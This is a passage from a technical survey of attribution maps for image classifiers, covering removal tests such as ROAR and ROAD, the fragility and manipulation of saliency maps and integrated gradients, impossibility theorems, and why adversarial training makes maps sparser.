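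A deeper limitation is that ROAR tests a new network, not the one that produced the map. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies only by the snow, and its map correctly highlights the snow. Once the snow is removed, the new network can learn to recognise the dogs themselves, and its high accuracy will count against a correct map. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that high accuracy is ambiguous, because the removed pixels may have been useless or merely redundant. A large drop in accuracy is stronger evidence that the removed pixels mattered. ROAR's evidence for the squared variants is therefore stronger than its evidence against the two basic methods.

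### Removal tests since then

Researchers still use ROAR. Kim and colleagues, for example, report that their spectral variant of integrated gradients had the lowest area under the ROAR accuracy curve on CIFAR-10. Retraining takes so much computation that most such tests use small datasets, and many researchers instead remove pixels without retraining and try to keep the altered images realistic. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* uses one such test, ROAD, to compare standard and robust models.

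The results of these tests depend on details that have little to do with the map. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, lists the size of the removed regions, the values that replace them, and whether researchers track the predicted class or the correct one. Sarpong and Commey add that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent. In one test, researchers remove the top features, and a large drop in the output indicates faithfulness. In another, they keep only those features, and a small drop indicates it. A third checks whether the attributions add up to the change in output. Integrated gradients pass this third test automatically because of completeness, so including it in an overall score gives them an advantage over saliency maps.

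A ranking also ignores the sizes of the scores. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) sets up a comparison of 15 methods, including signed gradients, unsigned gradients and integrated gradients with a black baseline. It removes pixels in order, and it also removes random groups of pixels and correlates each group's total attribution with the resulting drop in output. The second test is fairer for integrated gradients than for unsigned gradients, whose scores are not meant to be added up.

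### The same prediction with a different map

Small changes to an image can alter its map while the prediction stays the same. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested this on 512 ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly, with changes of at most 8 brightness steps out of 255. Randomly raising or lowering each pixel by 8 left less than 30% overlap between the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after, for both gradients and integrated gradients. Deliberate attacks changed the maps more, in one case moving the highlighted area from a trailer truck to a cloud above it.

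Integrated gradients were the hardest of the tested methods to attack. This may be partly because each attribution is the product of two factors, and one of them, the pixel's difference from the baseline, barely changes when the pixel shifts by 8 steps. If so, this factor makes the map look stable, just as it keeps the bird visible under random weights.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that they could alter an image to make its map match a target of their choice. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog so that its map looked like the map of a cat, with almost no change in any of the network's outputs. The technique worked for all six methods they tried, including gradients and integrated gradients.

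They trace the effect to curvature. All the images that give a class the same score form a surface in the space of possible images, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to that surface. An attacker who moves along the surface leaves the score unchanged. If the surface is flat, the gradient keeps its direction, but if it bends sharply, the gradient turns with it. For a circle of radius 0.1, moving only 0.16 along the edge turns the perpendicular by about 90 degrees. In general, for a smooth network, the change in the gradient's direction n between two nearby points p and q on the surface is limited by

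‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ_max| × d(p, q)

where λ_max is the strongest curvature nearby and d is the distance along the surface. ReLU networks have kinks, where the curvature is unlimited. When Dombrowski and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with a smooth approximation while computing the maps, they could recover the original maps from the altered images.

The fragility comes more from the network than from the attribution method. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the saliency map is correct both before and after the change, because the network's gradients differ between the two images. A user who wants one explanation to hold for all photographs that look the same still cannot rely on either map.

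### What complete and linear methods cannot tell

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a broad class of models, no complete and linear attribution method, such as integrated gradients, can guarantee better than guessing at how a model would respond to a change in one feature near a given input. An example is predicting whether the score would rise or fall if a pixel became a little brighter.

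Here "linear" means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature must get the attribution it would get from its own function alone. This is a weaker requirement than the linearity axiom.

The theorem assumes that the baseline has some weight outside the range of changes in question, which is usually true of a black image. It also assumes that, for any behaviour near the input, the class of possible models includes models that behave that way there and follow a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

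A single input is enough to show why the method fails. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual value 1, and compare two models:

f(z) = z

g(z) = (11/9)z up to z = 0.9, and 2 − z after that

Both models go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both. But near the input, raising z increases f and decreases g. This difference shows up in their gradients, which are 1 and −1, but not in their attributions.

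The general result is about any rule that reads the attribution and decides between two behaviours, say "rises" and "falls". Call its worst-case chance of being right *specificity* for models of the first kind and *sensitivity* for models of the second. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, and a rule that always answers "rises" scores 1 and 0. No rule based on a complete and linear attribution is guaranteed to do better than these. The theorem also covers methods that change the path, such as Guided IG, because all paths give the same attributions when a model is a sum of single-feature functions.

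This is a worst-case result over all models in the class, so attributions might still be informative for the models that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on networks trained on five tables of data and three image collections, including CIFAR-10. They varied each feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions could be used to predict which direction raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. Integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients did much better on some of the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

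The theorem applies to gradients unless the change to a feature is small enough. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for such small changes, gradients can always distinguish a feature that affects the output from one that does not, while complete and linear methods still cannot. On images, a change of 10% of a pixel's range is apparently too large for this guarantee to apply, which fits the evidence that slopes in image classifiers vary quickly. The theorem also does not apply to linear models, since their slopes are the same everywhere.

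The other option is to skip the map and query the model directly. One can test whether a ten-pixel watermark affects the output by changing those pixels many times and recording the output. For a model whose output cannot change faster than its input, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would give a more than 90% chance of detecting an output change larger than 1%, with no false alarms. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this method can test a specific suspicion about a small part of the image but cannot replace a map of the whole photograph.

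## How do both kinds of map change after adversarial training?

After adversarial training, saliency maps and integrated gradients both concentrate on fewer pixels, and the bright pixels follow the object's outlines more closely. Random noise in the image also changes both kinds of map less. The increase in concentration is usually larger for saliency maps because they start out more diffuse. Adversarially trained models are less accurate on ordinary images, in some experiments by a wide margin.

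### The first pictures

Tsipras and colleagues plotted gradients for MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, in which they merged related ImageNet classes into broad ones such as dog, bird and insect. They trained robust models with these budgets, on pixel values from 0 to 1:

| Budget | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 4/255 | 0.005 |
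| ℓ2 | 1.5 | 0.314 | 1 |

The standard models' gradients looked like noise, while the robust models' gradients followed edges and other visible features of the object. The ℓ∞ budget for Restricted ImageNet is little more than one brightness step out of 255, so adversarial training with even a small budget can visibly change the maps. The researchers did not smooth or average the gradients. For the colour photographs, they only clipped values more than three standard deviations from the mean and rescaled the rest.

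The plotted gradients are of the loss, not of a logit. Any term that all the logits share cancels in the gradient of the loss, as it does in the gradient of a probability, so it can't explain the contrast between standard and adversarially trained models.

Tsipras and colleagues presented only visual evidence, with no measurements of the gradients, and called the experiments "only exploratory". They showed randomly chosen images as well as selected ones, which guards against cherry-picking. They didn't try integrated gradients.

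### Skin lesions and the size of the budget

In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) compared both methods on photographs of skin lesions. They suspected that results from ordinary photographs might not carry over, because diagnosis depends more on small changes in texture than recognising everyday objects does. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 with ImageNet weights on 2,400 images of three kinds of lesion, including melanoma. Their ℓ2 budgets ranged from 0.5 to 9. A budget of 4 is enough to change every colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image by about 0.01, or 2.6 brightness steps.

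The researchers computed integrated gradients with two baselines, uniform noise and the image plus Gaussian noise. A black baseline would have been a poor choice because dark areas, which are a sign of melanoma, would have scored close to zero. Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline. With the second baseline, that difference is only noise, so any lesion shape in the map has to come from the gradients.

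Both kinds of map became more coherent as the budget rose to about 4, but noise returned at budgets of about 8 and above. The budget that gave the clearest map varied by image, usually between 3 and 5, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that the best budget may be specific to each image. But each budget produces a different classifier, so choosing the clearest map for each patient would mean explaining different patients' diagnoses with different models, when a hospital would presumably use only one.

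The researchers judged a map by whether its bright areas fell on the lesion. In one case, the map of the model trained with a budget of 1 mostly highlighted hairs, and larger budgets moved the highlights to the lesion. The later maps are better by this standard, but the first model may have relied on the hairs, in which case its map was correct. The maps of some robust models still highlighted hairs or dark regions. Removal tests might have helped show whether a model relied on the highlighted areas, but the researchers considered them unsuitable because the tests perturb the image and robust models are trained to resist perturbation.

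Training the same network again with a different random seed also changed the maps noticeably. A comparison between one standard model and one robust model therefore depends partly on chance.

The improvement was less consistent for coarser methods. Maps made by covering patches of the image localised the lesion well at a budget of 4.5 but not at several smaller ones, and Grad-CAM maps were most informative at 1.5. Another experiment suggests that the cleaner gradients come from the early layers. The researchers froze the first layers of a robust network and gave the rest some ordinary training at a low learning rate. Accuracy was about 3% higher than the fully robust model's but still below the standard model's, and the saliency maps became even less noisy.

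### Measuring sparsity

The *Gini index* measures how concentrated the attributions in a map are. Take the absolute values of the d attributions, sort them from the smallest, v₍₁₎, to the largest, v₍d₎, and calculate

G = 1 − 2 × Σ_k (v₍ₖ₎ / Σ_j v_j) × (d − k + 0.5)/d, for k = 1 to d

The index is 0 for four equal values, 0.5 for the values 0, 1, 2 and 5, and 0.75 for the values 0, 0, 0 and 1. Its maximum for d values is 1 − 1/d, which is almost 1 for an image. If a share p of the attributions are equal and the rest are zero, the index is 1 − p, so a map with an index of 0.7 is as concentrated as one that divides its attribution equally among 30% of the values.

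The index does not measure where the bright pixels are, so shuffling a map's pixels leaves its score unchanged. A map of pure Gaussian noise scores about 0.41.

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, used the index to compare robust models with standard ones. They also trained models with an ℓ1 penalty, which adds the sum of the absolute weights to the loss and is a traditional way to make weights sparse. They applied integrated gradients and DeepSHAP, a variant of DeepLIFT, to images and to two tables of data, one on mushrooms and one on spam. The table shows the average rise in the Gini index over the standard model, and the accuracy lost in percentage points:

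| Dataset | ε | Adversarial training: rise for IG | Rise for DeepSHAP | Accuracy lost | ℓ1 penalty: rise for IG | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 4.7 | 0.008 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 0.081 | no result | 0.57 | 0.022 | 1.51 |
| Mushroom | 0.1 | 0.06 | about the same as IG | 2.5 | 0.06 | 2.6 |
| Spambase | 0.1 | 0.17 | about the same as IG | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

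Fashion-MNIST consists of small grey pictures of clothing. DeepSHAP's software did not fully support the CIFAR-10 network.

On the two tabular datasets, which used logistic regression, the ℓ1 penalty made maps sparser almost as well as adversarial training did. It helped much less on the deep networks, even where it reduced accuracy more, so the sparser maps of robust deep networks don't seem to result simply from sparser weights. The gains on MNIST look modest partly because most of each image is black, so even a standard model's map can be quite sparse.

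Chalasani and colleagues report a budget of 1.0 for CIFAR-10, but this is on a scale of 0 to 255, so it is one brightness step, an eighth of the usual 8/255. Training against such a weak adversary explains why accuracy fell by only 0.57 points, and it would give little protection against the usual attack. Yet sparsity increased more than on any other image dataset, so sparser maps evidently don't require a highly robust model. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) also measures this effect and shows ImageNet saliency maps that stay sparse as the budget shrinks and become noisy only with ordinary training.

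### Measuring stability and the effect of removal

A map can be sparse and still be unstable or wrong. Researchers use three other measures to test for this.

The *structural similarity index* (SSIM), which researchers also use in randomisation tests, compares two maps patch by patch. It multiplies the factor for the patches' variances and covariance by a similar one for their means, μ_A and μ_B:

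(2μ_A μ_B + C) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C)

C is again a small constant, and identical patches score 1. To test stability, researchers add random noise to an image without changing the prediction, then compare the maps from before and after. A high score is good in this test, although it counted against a method in the randomisation tests.

*Relative output stability* (ROS) comes from Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*. They argued that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour changes, so a fair test has to take account of how much the output moved. Their measure is

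ROS = max over x′ of ‖(e_x − e_x′)/e_x‖ / max(‖h(x) − h(x′)‖, ε_min)

Here e_x is the attribution map of x, h(x) is the list of logits, and x′ ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted class. Dividing by e_x value by value makes the numerator a relative change, and the constant ε_min prevents division by zero. Despite the measure's name, a high value means an unstable map. Agarwal and colleagues tested the measure only on tabular data, such as credit records, so its use on images came later.

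*ROAD* (for "remove and debias") tests whether the classifier needs the pixels that a map ranks highest. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* to fix a fault in earlier removal tests, including ROAR. Those tests fill removed pixels with a fixed colour, so the shape of the filled area can reveal the class. For example, if the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right, a good map leads the test to erase the object, but a retrained network can still use the position of the filled area to answer correctly. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the shapes of the removed areas, and it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images.

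ROAD hides the holes in four steps:

1. Remove the highest-ranked pixels.
2. Set each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If some of the neighbours are missing too, solve for all the missing values together.
3. Add a little random noise.
4. Run the original classifier on the result, without retraining.

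If the direct neighbours of a missing pixel are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones are all 0.3, the new value is 0.5 before noise is added. When missing pixels were filled in this way, attribution methods ranked nearly the same with and without retraining. The rank correlation was 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were removed first. Skipping the retraining cuts computing time by about 99%.

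One way to summarise the test is to average the fall in the model's output over L removal steps:

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) × Σ_k (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)), for k = 1 to L

If the output falls from 1 to 0.8, 0.6 and then 0.4, the score is (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6)/4 = 0.3. A higher score means that the map ranked more important pixels first.

### Both methods on both kinds of model

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* applies all four measures to both attribution methods. The researchers trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes. They computed attributions for the logit of the predicted class, using a black image as the baseline for integrated gradients. They averaged the results over 1,000 test images that all their models classified correctly.

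The accuracies, in per cent, show how robust the models were:

| Dataset | Clean, standard | Clean, robust | Under attack, standard | Under attack, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9 | 79.9 | 9.5 | 67.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 | 80.5 | 4.8 | 54.3 |
| ImageNette | 96.3 | 70.8 | 1.6 | 12.2 |

Clean accuracy fell by about 10 points on the first two datasets and by more than 25 on ImageNette. The adversarially trained ImageNette model still failed on nearly nine images in ten under attack, even though the budget was only 1/255. The attack used in training also took steps of 2/255, twice the budget, so every step pushed each pixel to one end of its allowed range. For these reasons, the model's maps are weak evidence about the effects of robustness.

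The CIFAR-10 figures are also open to question, because the attack used for testing may have been weaker than the stated budget suggests. That budget is 0.1, or about 25 brightness steps, which is three times the usual size. Yet the robust accuracy of 54.3% is higher than the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported at 8/255.

| Dataset | Measure | Saliency, standard | Saliency, robust | IG, standard | IG, robust |
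|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Gini (higher is sparser) | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| | ROS (lower is better) | 11.03 | 13.12 | 7.26 | 9.19 |
| | ROAD (higher is better) | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gini | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| | ROS | 2.33 | 2.55 | 4.25 | 4.48 |
| | ROAD | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| ImageNette | Gini | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| | ROS | 2.74 | 2.88 | 5.56 | 5.60 |
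| | ROAD | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

Maps were sparser after adversarial training in all six comparisons. On CIFAR-10, the standard model's saliency map was as concentrated as a map with its attribution spread equally over 51% of the values, compared with 32% for the robust model. For integrated gradients, the shares were 39% and 29%, so the two methods differed much less in sparsity on the robust model. Integrated gradients were sparser on the standard model probably because they multiply by pixel values, which shrinks the attributions in dark parts of the image regardless of what the network has learned. On ImageNette, where the model was barely robust, sparsity hardly changed.

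The ROAD scores changed less consistently. They rose for both methods on CIFAR-10, rose only for integrated gradients on ImageNette, and fell slightly for both on Fashion-MNIST. The choice of attribution method affected the scores much more than adversarial training did. Integrated gradients scored 0.10 to 0.27 higher than saliency maps on every model, while adversarial training never changed a score by more than 0.07.

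Even the gains on CIFAR-10 don't establish that the robust model's maps are better. Rong and colleagues designed ROAD to compare attribution methods on a single model. When two models are compared, a larger fall may only mean that one is more sensitive to filled-in pixels, whichever pixels are removed. The comparison lacks a control that removes random pixels from both models' inputs, which would show how much of the difference comes from this sensitivity.

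### Two stability measures that disagree

Structural similarity improved on all three datasets. When the researchers added Gaussian noise to the images, the standard models' maps lost their structure fastest. But ROS got worse in every comparison, by 19% for saliency maps and 27% for integrated gradients on Fashion-MNIST, and by less than 10% on the other datasets. The researchers conclude that adversarial training makes maps more stable when the input changes but less stable relative to the output.

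A calculation for a single-layer model explains why the maps should be steadier against noise. Let the score be H(w·x), where H is a smooth function, and let x′ be a nearby image and u the baseline. The change in each map then has an upper limit:

Saliency: max|H″| × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖

Integrated gradients: (max|H′| × ‖w‖ + ½ × max|H″| × ‖w‖² × ‖x − u‖) × ‖x′ − x‖

Both limits fall if training makes the weights smaller or the function less curved. The formula for integrated gradients has an extra term that remains even when H is a straight line. The saliency map is then the same for every image, but the integrated gradients still change with the pixel values.

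These limits concern how much the map changes for a given change in the image. ROS instead divides the map's change by the change in the logits, which adversarial training is meant to make small. A robust model can therefore have a steadier map but a higher, and so worse, ROS score. Suppose some noise changes a standard model's map by 50% and its logits by 2, for a ratio of 0.25. If the same noise changes a robust model's map by 20% and its logits by 0.5, the ratio is 0.4.

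Sparsity can also raise ROS, because the measure uses relative changes. An attribution that goes from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as a change of 100%, while one that goes from 0.100 to 0.101 counts as 1%. A sparse map has many values near zero, where tiny shifts produce large relative changes. The higher ROS of robust models means that their maps change more, in relative terms, for each unit of change in the logits. But the structural similarity results suggest that a person comparing the maps for two noisy copies of a photograph would see less difference between them with a robust model.

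### Smoothing inside the network

To reduce ROS, the researchers added a smoothing block near the start of the network. If A is a set of feature maps (the grids of activations that a layer produces), the block computes

A + Conv₁ₓ₁(Gaussian blur of A)

The blur averages each activation with its neighbours in a 3 by 3 window, and the 1 by 1 convolution learns to mix the blurred maps. Adding the original A keeps the fine detail available to later layers. The block is part of the network during adversarial training, so unlike SmoothGrad, it changes the classifier and not just how it is explained.

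Smoothing kept nearly all the sparsity and improved structural similarity further, most clearly on ImageNette. It lowered ROS by varying amounts. For saliency maps, ROS fell from 13.12 to 11.77 on Fashion-MNIST, from 2.88 to 2.77 on ImageNette and from 2.55 to 2.54 on CIFAR-10. For integrated gradients, it fell from 9.19 to 8.56 on Fashion-MNIST, from 4.48 to 4.36 on CIFAR-10 and from 5.60 to 5.57 on ImageNette. After smoothing, all six values were still above those of the standard models.

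The block's position also matters. On CIFAR-10, the ROS of saliency maps exceeded the standard model's by 0.21 with the block after the first group of layers, 0.23 after the second and 0.24 after the third. Without the block, the difference was 0.22, so the later positions were no better than leaving it out.

No filter was best in every case. On Fashion-MNIST, replacing the Gaussian blur with a median filter reduced ROS for saliency maps to 10.01, better than the standard model's, but raised it for integrated gradients to 11.94, the worst of all the models tested. On ImageNette, the mean and median filters each brought ROS below the standard model's for both methods.

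The researchers report that smoothing doesn't reduce faithfulness. The ROAD scores support this for saliency maps, where they improved on all three datasets, including from 0.13 to 0.19 on ImageNette. For integrated gradients, the score fell from 0.31 to 0.28 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.40 to 0.38 on ImageNette, and stayed at 0.49 on CIFAR-10. Smoothing also lowered clean accuracy on ImageNette by another 4 points, to 66.6%.

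### What people thought of the maps

The same researchers asked 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision to rate saliency maps of images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They did not include integrated gradients. The participants saw maps from a standard model, a robust model and a robust model with smoothing, in random order and without being told which was which. They rated from 1 to 5 whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision, and whether it made them trust the classification:

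| | Standard | Robust | Robust with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

In a side-by-side comparison, 58% of participants found the smoothed model's map the easiest to understand, 27% chose the robust model's and 15% the standard model's. Participants often called the standard maps too noisy. Some described the robust maps as sharper but incomplete, because the maps lacked structure around the object.

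Most of the gain in trust came from adversarial training, and smoothing added only 0.06. The ratings measure only how convincing the maps look, since participants didn't have to predict what a model would do with a new image or spot a wrong classification from its map. On ordinary test images, the robust models made about twice as many mistakes as the standard ones on both datasets, so the clearer maps led people to trust the less accurate classifiers more.

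## Why does adversarial training make the maps sparser?

An ℓ∞ attack can exploit every pixel that a classifier responds to, including pixels that barely help it with ordinary images. Responding to such a pixel hurts the classifier under attack more than it helps, so adversarial training pushes the response towards zero. A short calculation shows this for linear classifiers, but the support for deep networks comes from an approximation, a limit theorem about two-layer networks, and experiments.

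### The cost of a weight

Let the two classes be y = +1 and y = −1, and let a linear classifier predict the sign of w·x. The *margin*, y·(w·x), is positive when the prediction is correct, and common losses fall as it grows. An ℓ∞ attack can shift the score by up to ε‖w‖₁, so the worst-case margin is

y·(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁

A training step on one example therefore moves weight i in proportion to

y·xᵢ − ε·sign(wᵢ)

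The first term moves the weight to fit the data, and its average over all examples is the *strength* of feature i. The second term pushes the weight towards zero, with the same force however small the weight already is.

Suppose a feature has a strength of 0.1 and ε is 0.3. While its weight is positive, the average push is about 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. If the weight drops below zero, the push becomes about 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, so the weight always returns to near zero. A feature with a strength of 0.5 gets a push of about +0.2 and keeps its weight. These averages are approximate because examples with a small margin have a steeper loss and contribute more to the average.

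Goodfellow and colleagues derived the ε‖w‖₁ term for logistic regression and compared it with an ordinary ℓ1 penalty, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. In adversarial training the term sits inside the loss:

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y·(w·x)))

Once the margin is well above ε‖w‖₁, this loss is almost flat and puts little pressure on the weights to shrink, whereas an ordinary ℓ1 penalty keeps shrinking them at full strength. In experiments on handwritten digits, a deep network trained well against attacks with ε = 0.25, but an ℓ1 penalty on its first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 was too strong and left the training error above 5%.

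### A worked example

Tsipras and colleagues describe artificial data with one reliable feature and many weak ones. The reliable feature equals the label y with probability p and −y otherwise. The weak features follow normal distributions whose means are shifted slightly towards y. For example, p could be 0.95, with 100 weak features of mean 0.3·y and variance 1, and ε = 0.6.

The best standard classifier adds up the log-odds from each feature. The first contributes log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 per unit, and each weak feature contributes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 per unit:

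S = 2.94·x₁ + 0.6·(x₂ + … + x₁₀₁)

The first feature alone would give 95% accuracy. The full score gives about 99.9% because the noise in the weak features mostly cancels when the classifier adds them together.

The saliency map of this model is its list of weights. The weights sum to 62.94, and the first feature's weight is only about 5% of that total. For integrated gradients with a zero baseline, which lies midway between the classes, each feature's attribution is its weight times its value. On a typical example of the positive class, the first feature's attribution is 2.94, while the other features' attributions have an expected sum of 100 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 18.

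An attacker who moves every feature by 0.6 against the label shifts the score by 0.6 × 62.94 = 37.8, far more than the typical total of 20.9. The attack changes the weak features' mean to −0.3·y, so on average they point to the wrong class.

The first feature has a strength of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, which is above ε = 0.6, but each weak feature has a strength of only 0.3. Each unit of weight on a weak feature therefore changes the worst-case margin by 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3 on average. Dropping the weak features raises the average worst-case margin and removes noise. Tsipras and colleagues prove, for the loss used in support vector machines, that the best robust classifier gives all the weak features zero weight when ε is at least twice their mean.

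| | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| First feature's share of the saliency map | 5% | 100% |
| Gini index of the saliency map | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| Gini index of integrated gradients, typical example | about 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Clean accuracy | 99.9% | 95% |
| Accuracy under attack | 0.2% | 95% |

As in trained image classifiers, integrated gradients start out sparser, so adversarial training has less left to add.

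The standard model's diffuse map is correct, since that model uses all 101 features. Whether the robust model's map is sparser also depends on the size of the budget. With ε = 0.2, each weak feature would still add an average of 0.1 per unit of weight to the worst-case margin, so the robust model would keep them all.

Tsipras and colleagues found the same threshold in a linear classifier that told handwritten 5s from 7s. With ordinary training, the classifier gave weight even to pixels with almost no correlation with the label, while with adversarial training at ε = 0.2, it gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. Some of the weakest correlations may be due to chance, since a pixel unrelated to the class will typically show a correlation of about 1% in a sample of 10,000 images.

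They also removed the weak pixels by hand and trained a classifier normally on the rest. When they kept only a few of the strongest pixels, this classifier withstood attacks better than the adversarially trained one. So in the linear case, dropping weak features seems to account for most of what adversarial training achieves.

### Why the shape of the budget matters

The sum of absolute weights appears because of the ℓ∞ budget. For any way of measuring the size of a perturbation, the most damaging shift of a linear score is ε times the *dual norm* of the weights:

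‖w‖\* = max over ‖u‖ ≤ 1 of u·w

Under ℓ∞, each entry of u can independently be +1 or −1. The best u matches the signs of the weights, which gives |w₁| + … + |wₙ|, the ℓ1 norm. Under ℓ2, the best u points in the same direction as w, which gives the ordinary length ‖w‖₂.

The vectors (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) both have an ℓ2 norm of 1, but their ℓ1 norms are 1 and 1.41, so only an ℓ1 penalty is smaller for the sparse vector. The ℓ2 penalty's gradient for a single weight, ε·wᵢ/‖w‖₂, also differs from the ℓ1 penalty's. It shrinks as the weight shrinks, so the weights on weak features get smaller without reaching zero.

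Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, show this for models that predict a number y with a linear function x·β. The worst-case squared error has the exact form

(|y − x·β| + ε‖β‖\*)²

They fitted such models to data on 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each. As the ℓ∞ budget grew, the coefficients changed in almost the same way as in the Lasso, a regression method whose ℓ1 penalty sets some coefficients to zero. With an ℓ2 budget, they behaved much as in ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients but rarely sets any to zero.

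*Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (2024) shows that if a feature's true coefficient is zero and the perturbation size ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of examples n grows, the limiting distribution can give positive probability to an estimate of exactly zero. The paper describes this as an advantage of ℓ∞ over other perturbation budgets.

Ribeiro and colleagues also proved a result about linear regression with more parameters than examples, where many solutions usually fit the training data perfectly. The ordinary training loss is the same for all of these solutions, but adversarial training with any budget above zero and below a certain threshold selects the one with the smallest dual norm. A tiny ℓ∞ budget therefore selects the same solution as a moderate one. This may help explain why the saliency maps of ImageNet networks stay sparse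 at very small budgets, although the theorem does not cover such networks.

### Theorems for one-layer networks

Chalasani and colleagues prove a more general result for one-layer networks, whose output depends on the input only through w·x. They assume a convex loss that never rises as the margin grows, and they shift each feature so that its averages in the two classes are aᵢ and −aᵢ. The number aᵢ is then the feature's strength. If the feature is independent of the others within each class, the expected training step satisfies

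- E[Δwᵢ] = ḡ × aᵢ, if wᵢ = 0
- sign(wᵢ) × E[Δwᵢ] ≤ ḡ × (aᵢ·sign(wᵢ) − ε), if wᵢ ≠ 0

Here ḡ, the average slope of the loss under attack, is never negative. The weight shrinks on average when the right-hand side of the second line is negative. This happens to every weight with the wrong sign, and to weights with the right sign if the feature's strength is below ε. Because ḡ falls as the model fits the data better, the pruning should be strongest early in training.

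The theorem describes a single training step, not the final weights. Its first line shows that a weight at exactly zero gets pushed away, so weak weights hover near zero rather than settle there. The theorem also assumes that features are independent, which is a poor assumption for photographs because neighbouring pixels are similar. Chalasani and colleagues allow features within a group to depend on each other, but each group must be independent of everything outside it, and in a photograph a group might have to include the whole image.

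In a one-layer network, sparse weights lead directly to sparse maps. For an output F(x) = H(w·x), *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* gives the gradient as H′(w·x)·w. This is the weight vector times a single number, so wherever the gradient isn't zero, the map has the same Gini index for every image. Chalasani and colleagues derive a closed form for integrated gradients:

IGᵢ(x) = [F(x) − F(x′)] × wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) / Σⱼ wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)

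Each feature's share of the change in output equals its share of the change in w·x, so a feature with zero weight gets nothing. In the worked example, the first feature accounts for 2.94 of the 20.94 change in w·x, or 14%. If the output is a probability that rises from 0.5 at the baseline to almost 1, the first feature gets 0.07 and the weak features together get 0.43.

Another of their theorems connects adversarial training with stable attributions. Suppose one trains in the ordinary way but adds a penalty on the integrated gradients of the loss L between an image x and its worst neighbour z. For one-layer networks, this gives exactly the adversarial loss:

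L(x) + max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖IG(z; x)‖₁ = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ)

By completeness, the attributions from an input x to a neighbour z add up to the change in the loss. At the worst neighbour of a one-layer network, the change in every feature raises the loss, so no attributions cancel and the sum of their absolute values equals the change in the loss. In a deep network, positive and negative attributions can cancel, so the sum of their absolute values can be larger than the change in the loss. A model can therefore have a low adversarial loss without having stable attributions.

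The penalty is also only a proxy for the change a user would notice, which is the difference between the two images' class-score maps when both are computed from the same fixed baseline. Chalasani and colleagues argue informally that the penalty and this difference are similar. They are equal for a linear score, but not in general.

### From weights to gradients

Sparse weights don't seem to explain the sparser maps of deep networks, where an ℓ1 penalty on the weights helped little. There, the input gradient takes over the role of the weight vector. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, show this by approximating the loss near an image with a straight line:

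max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁

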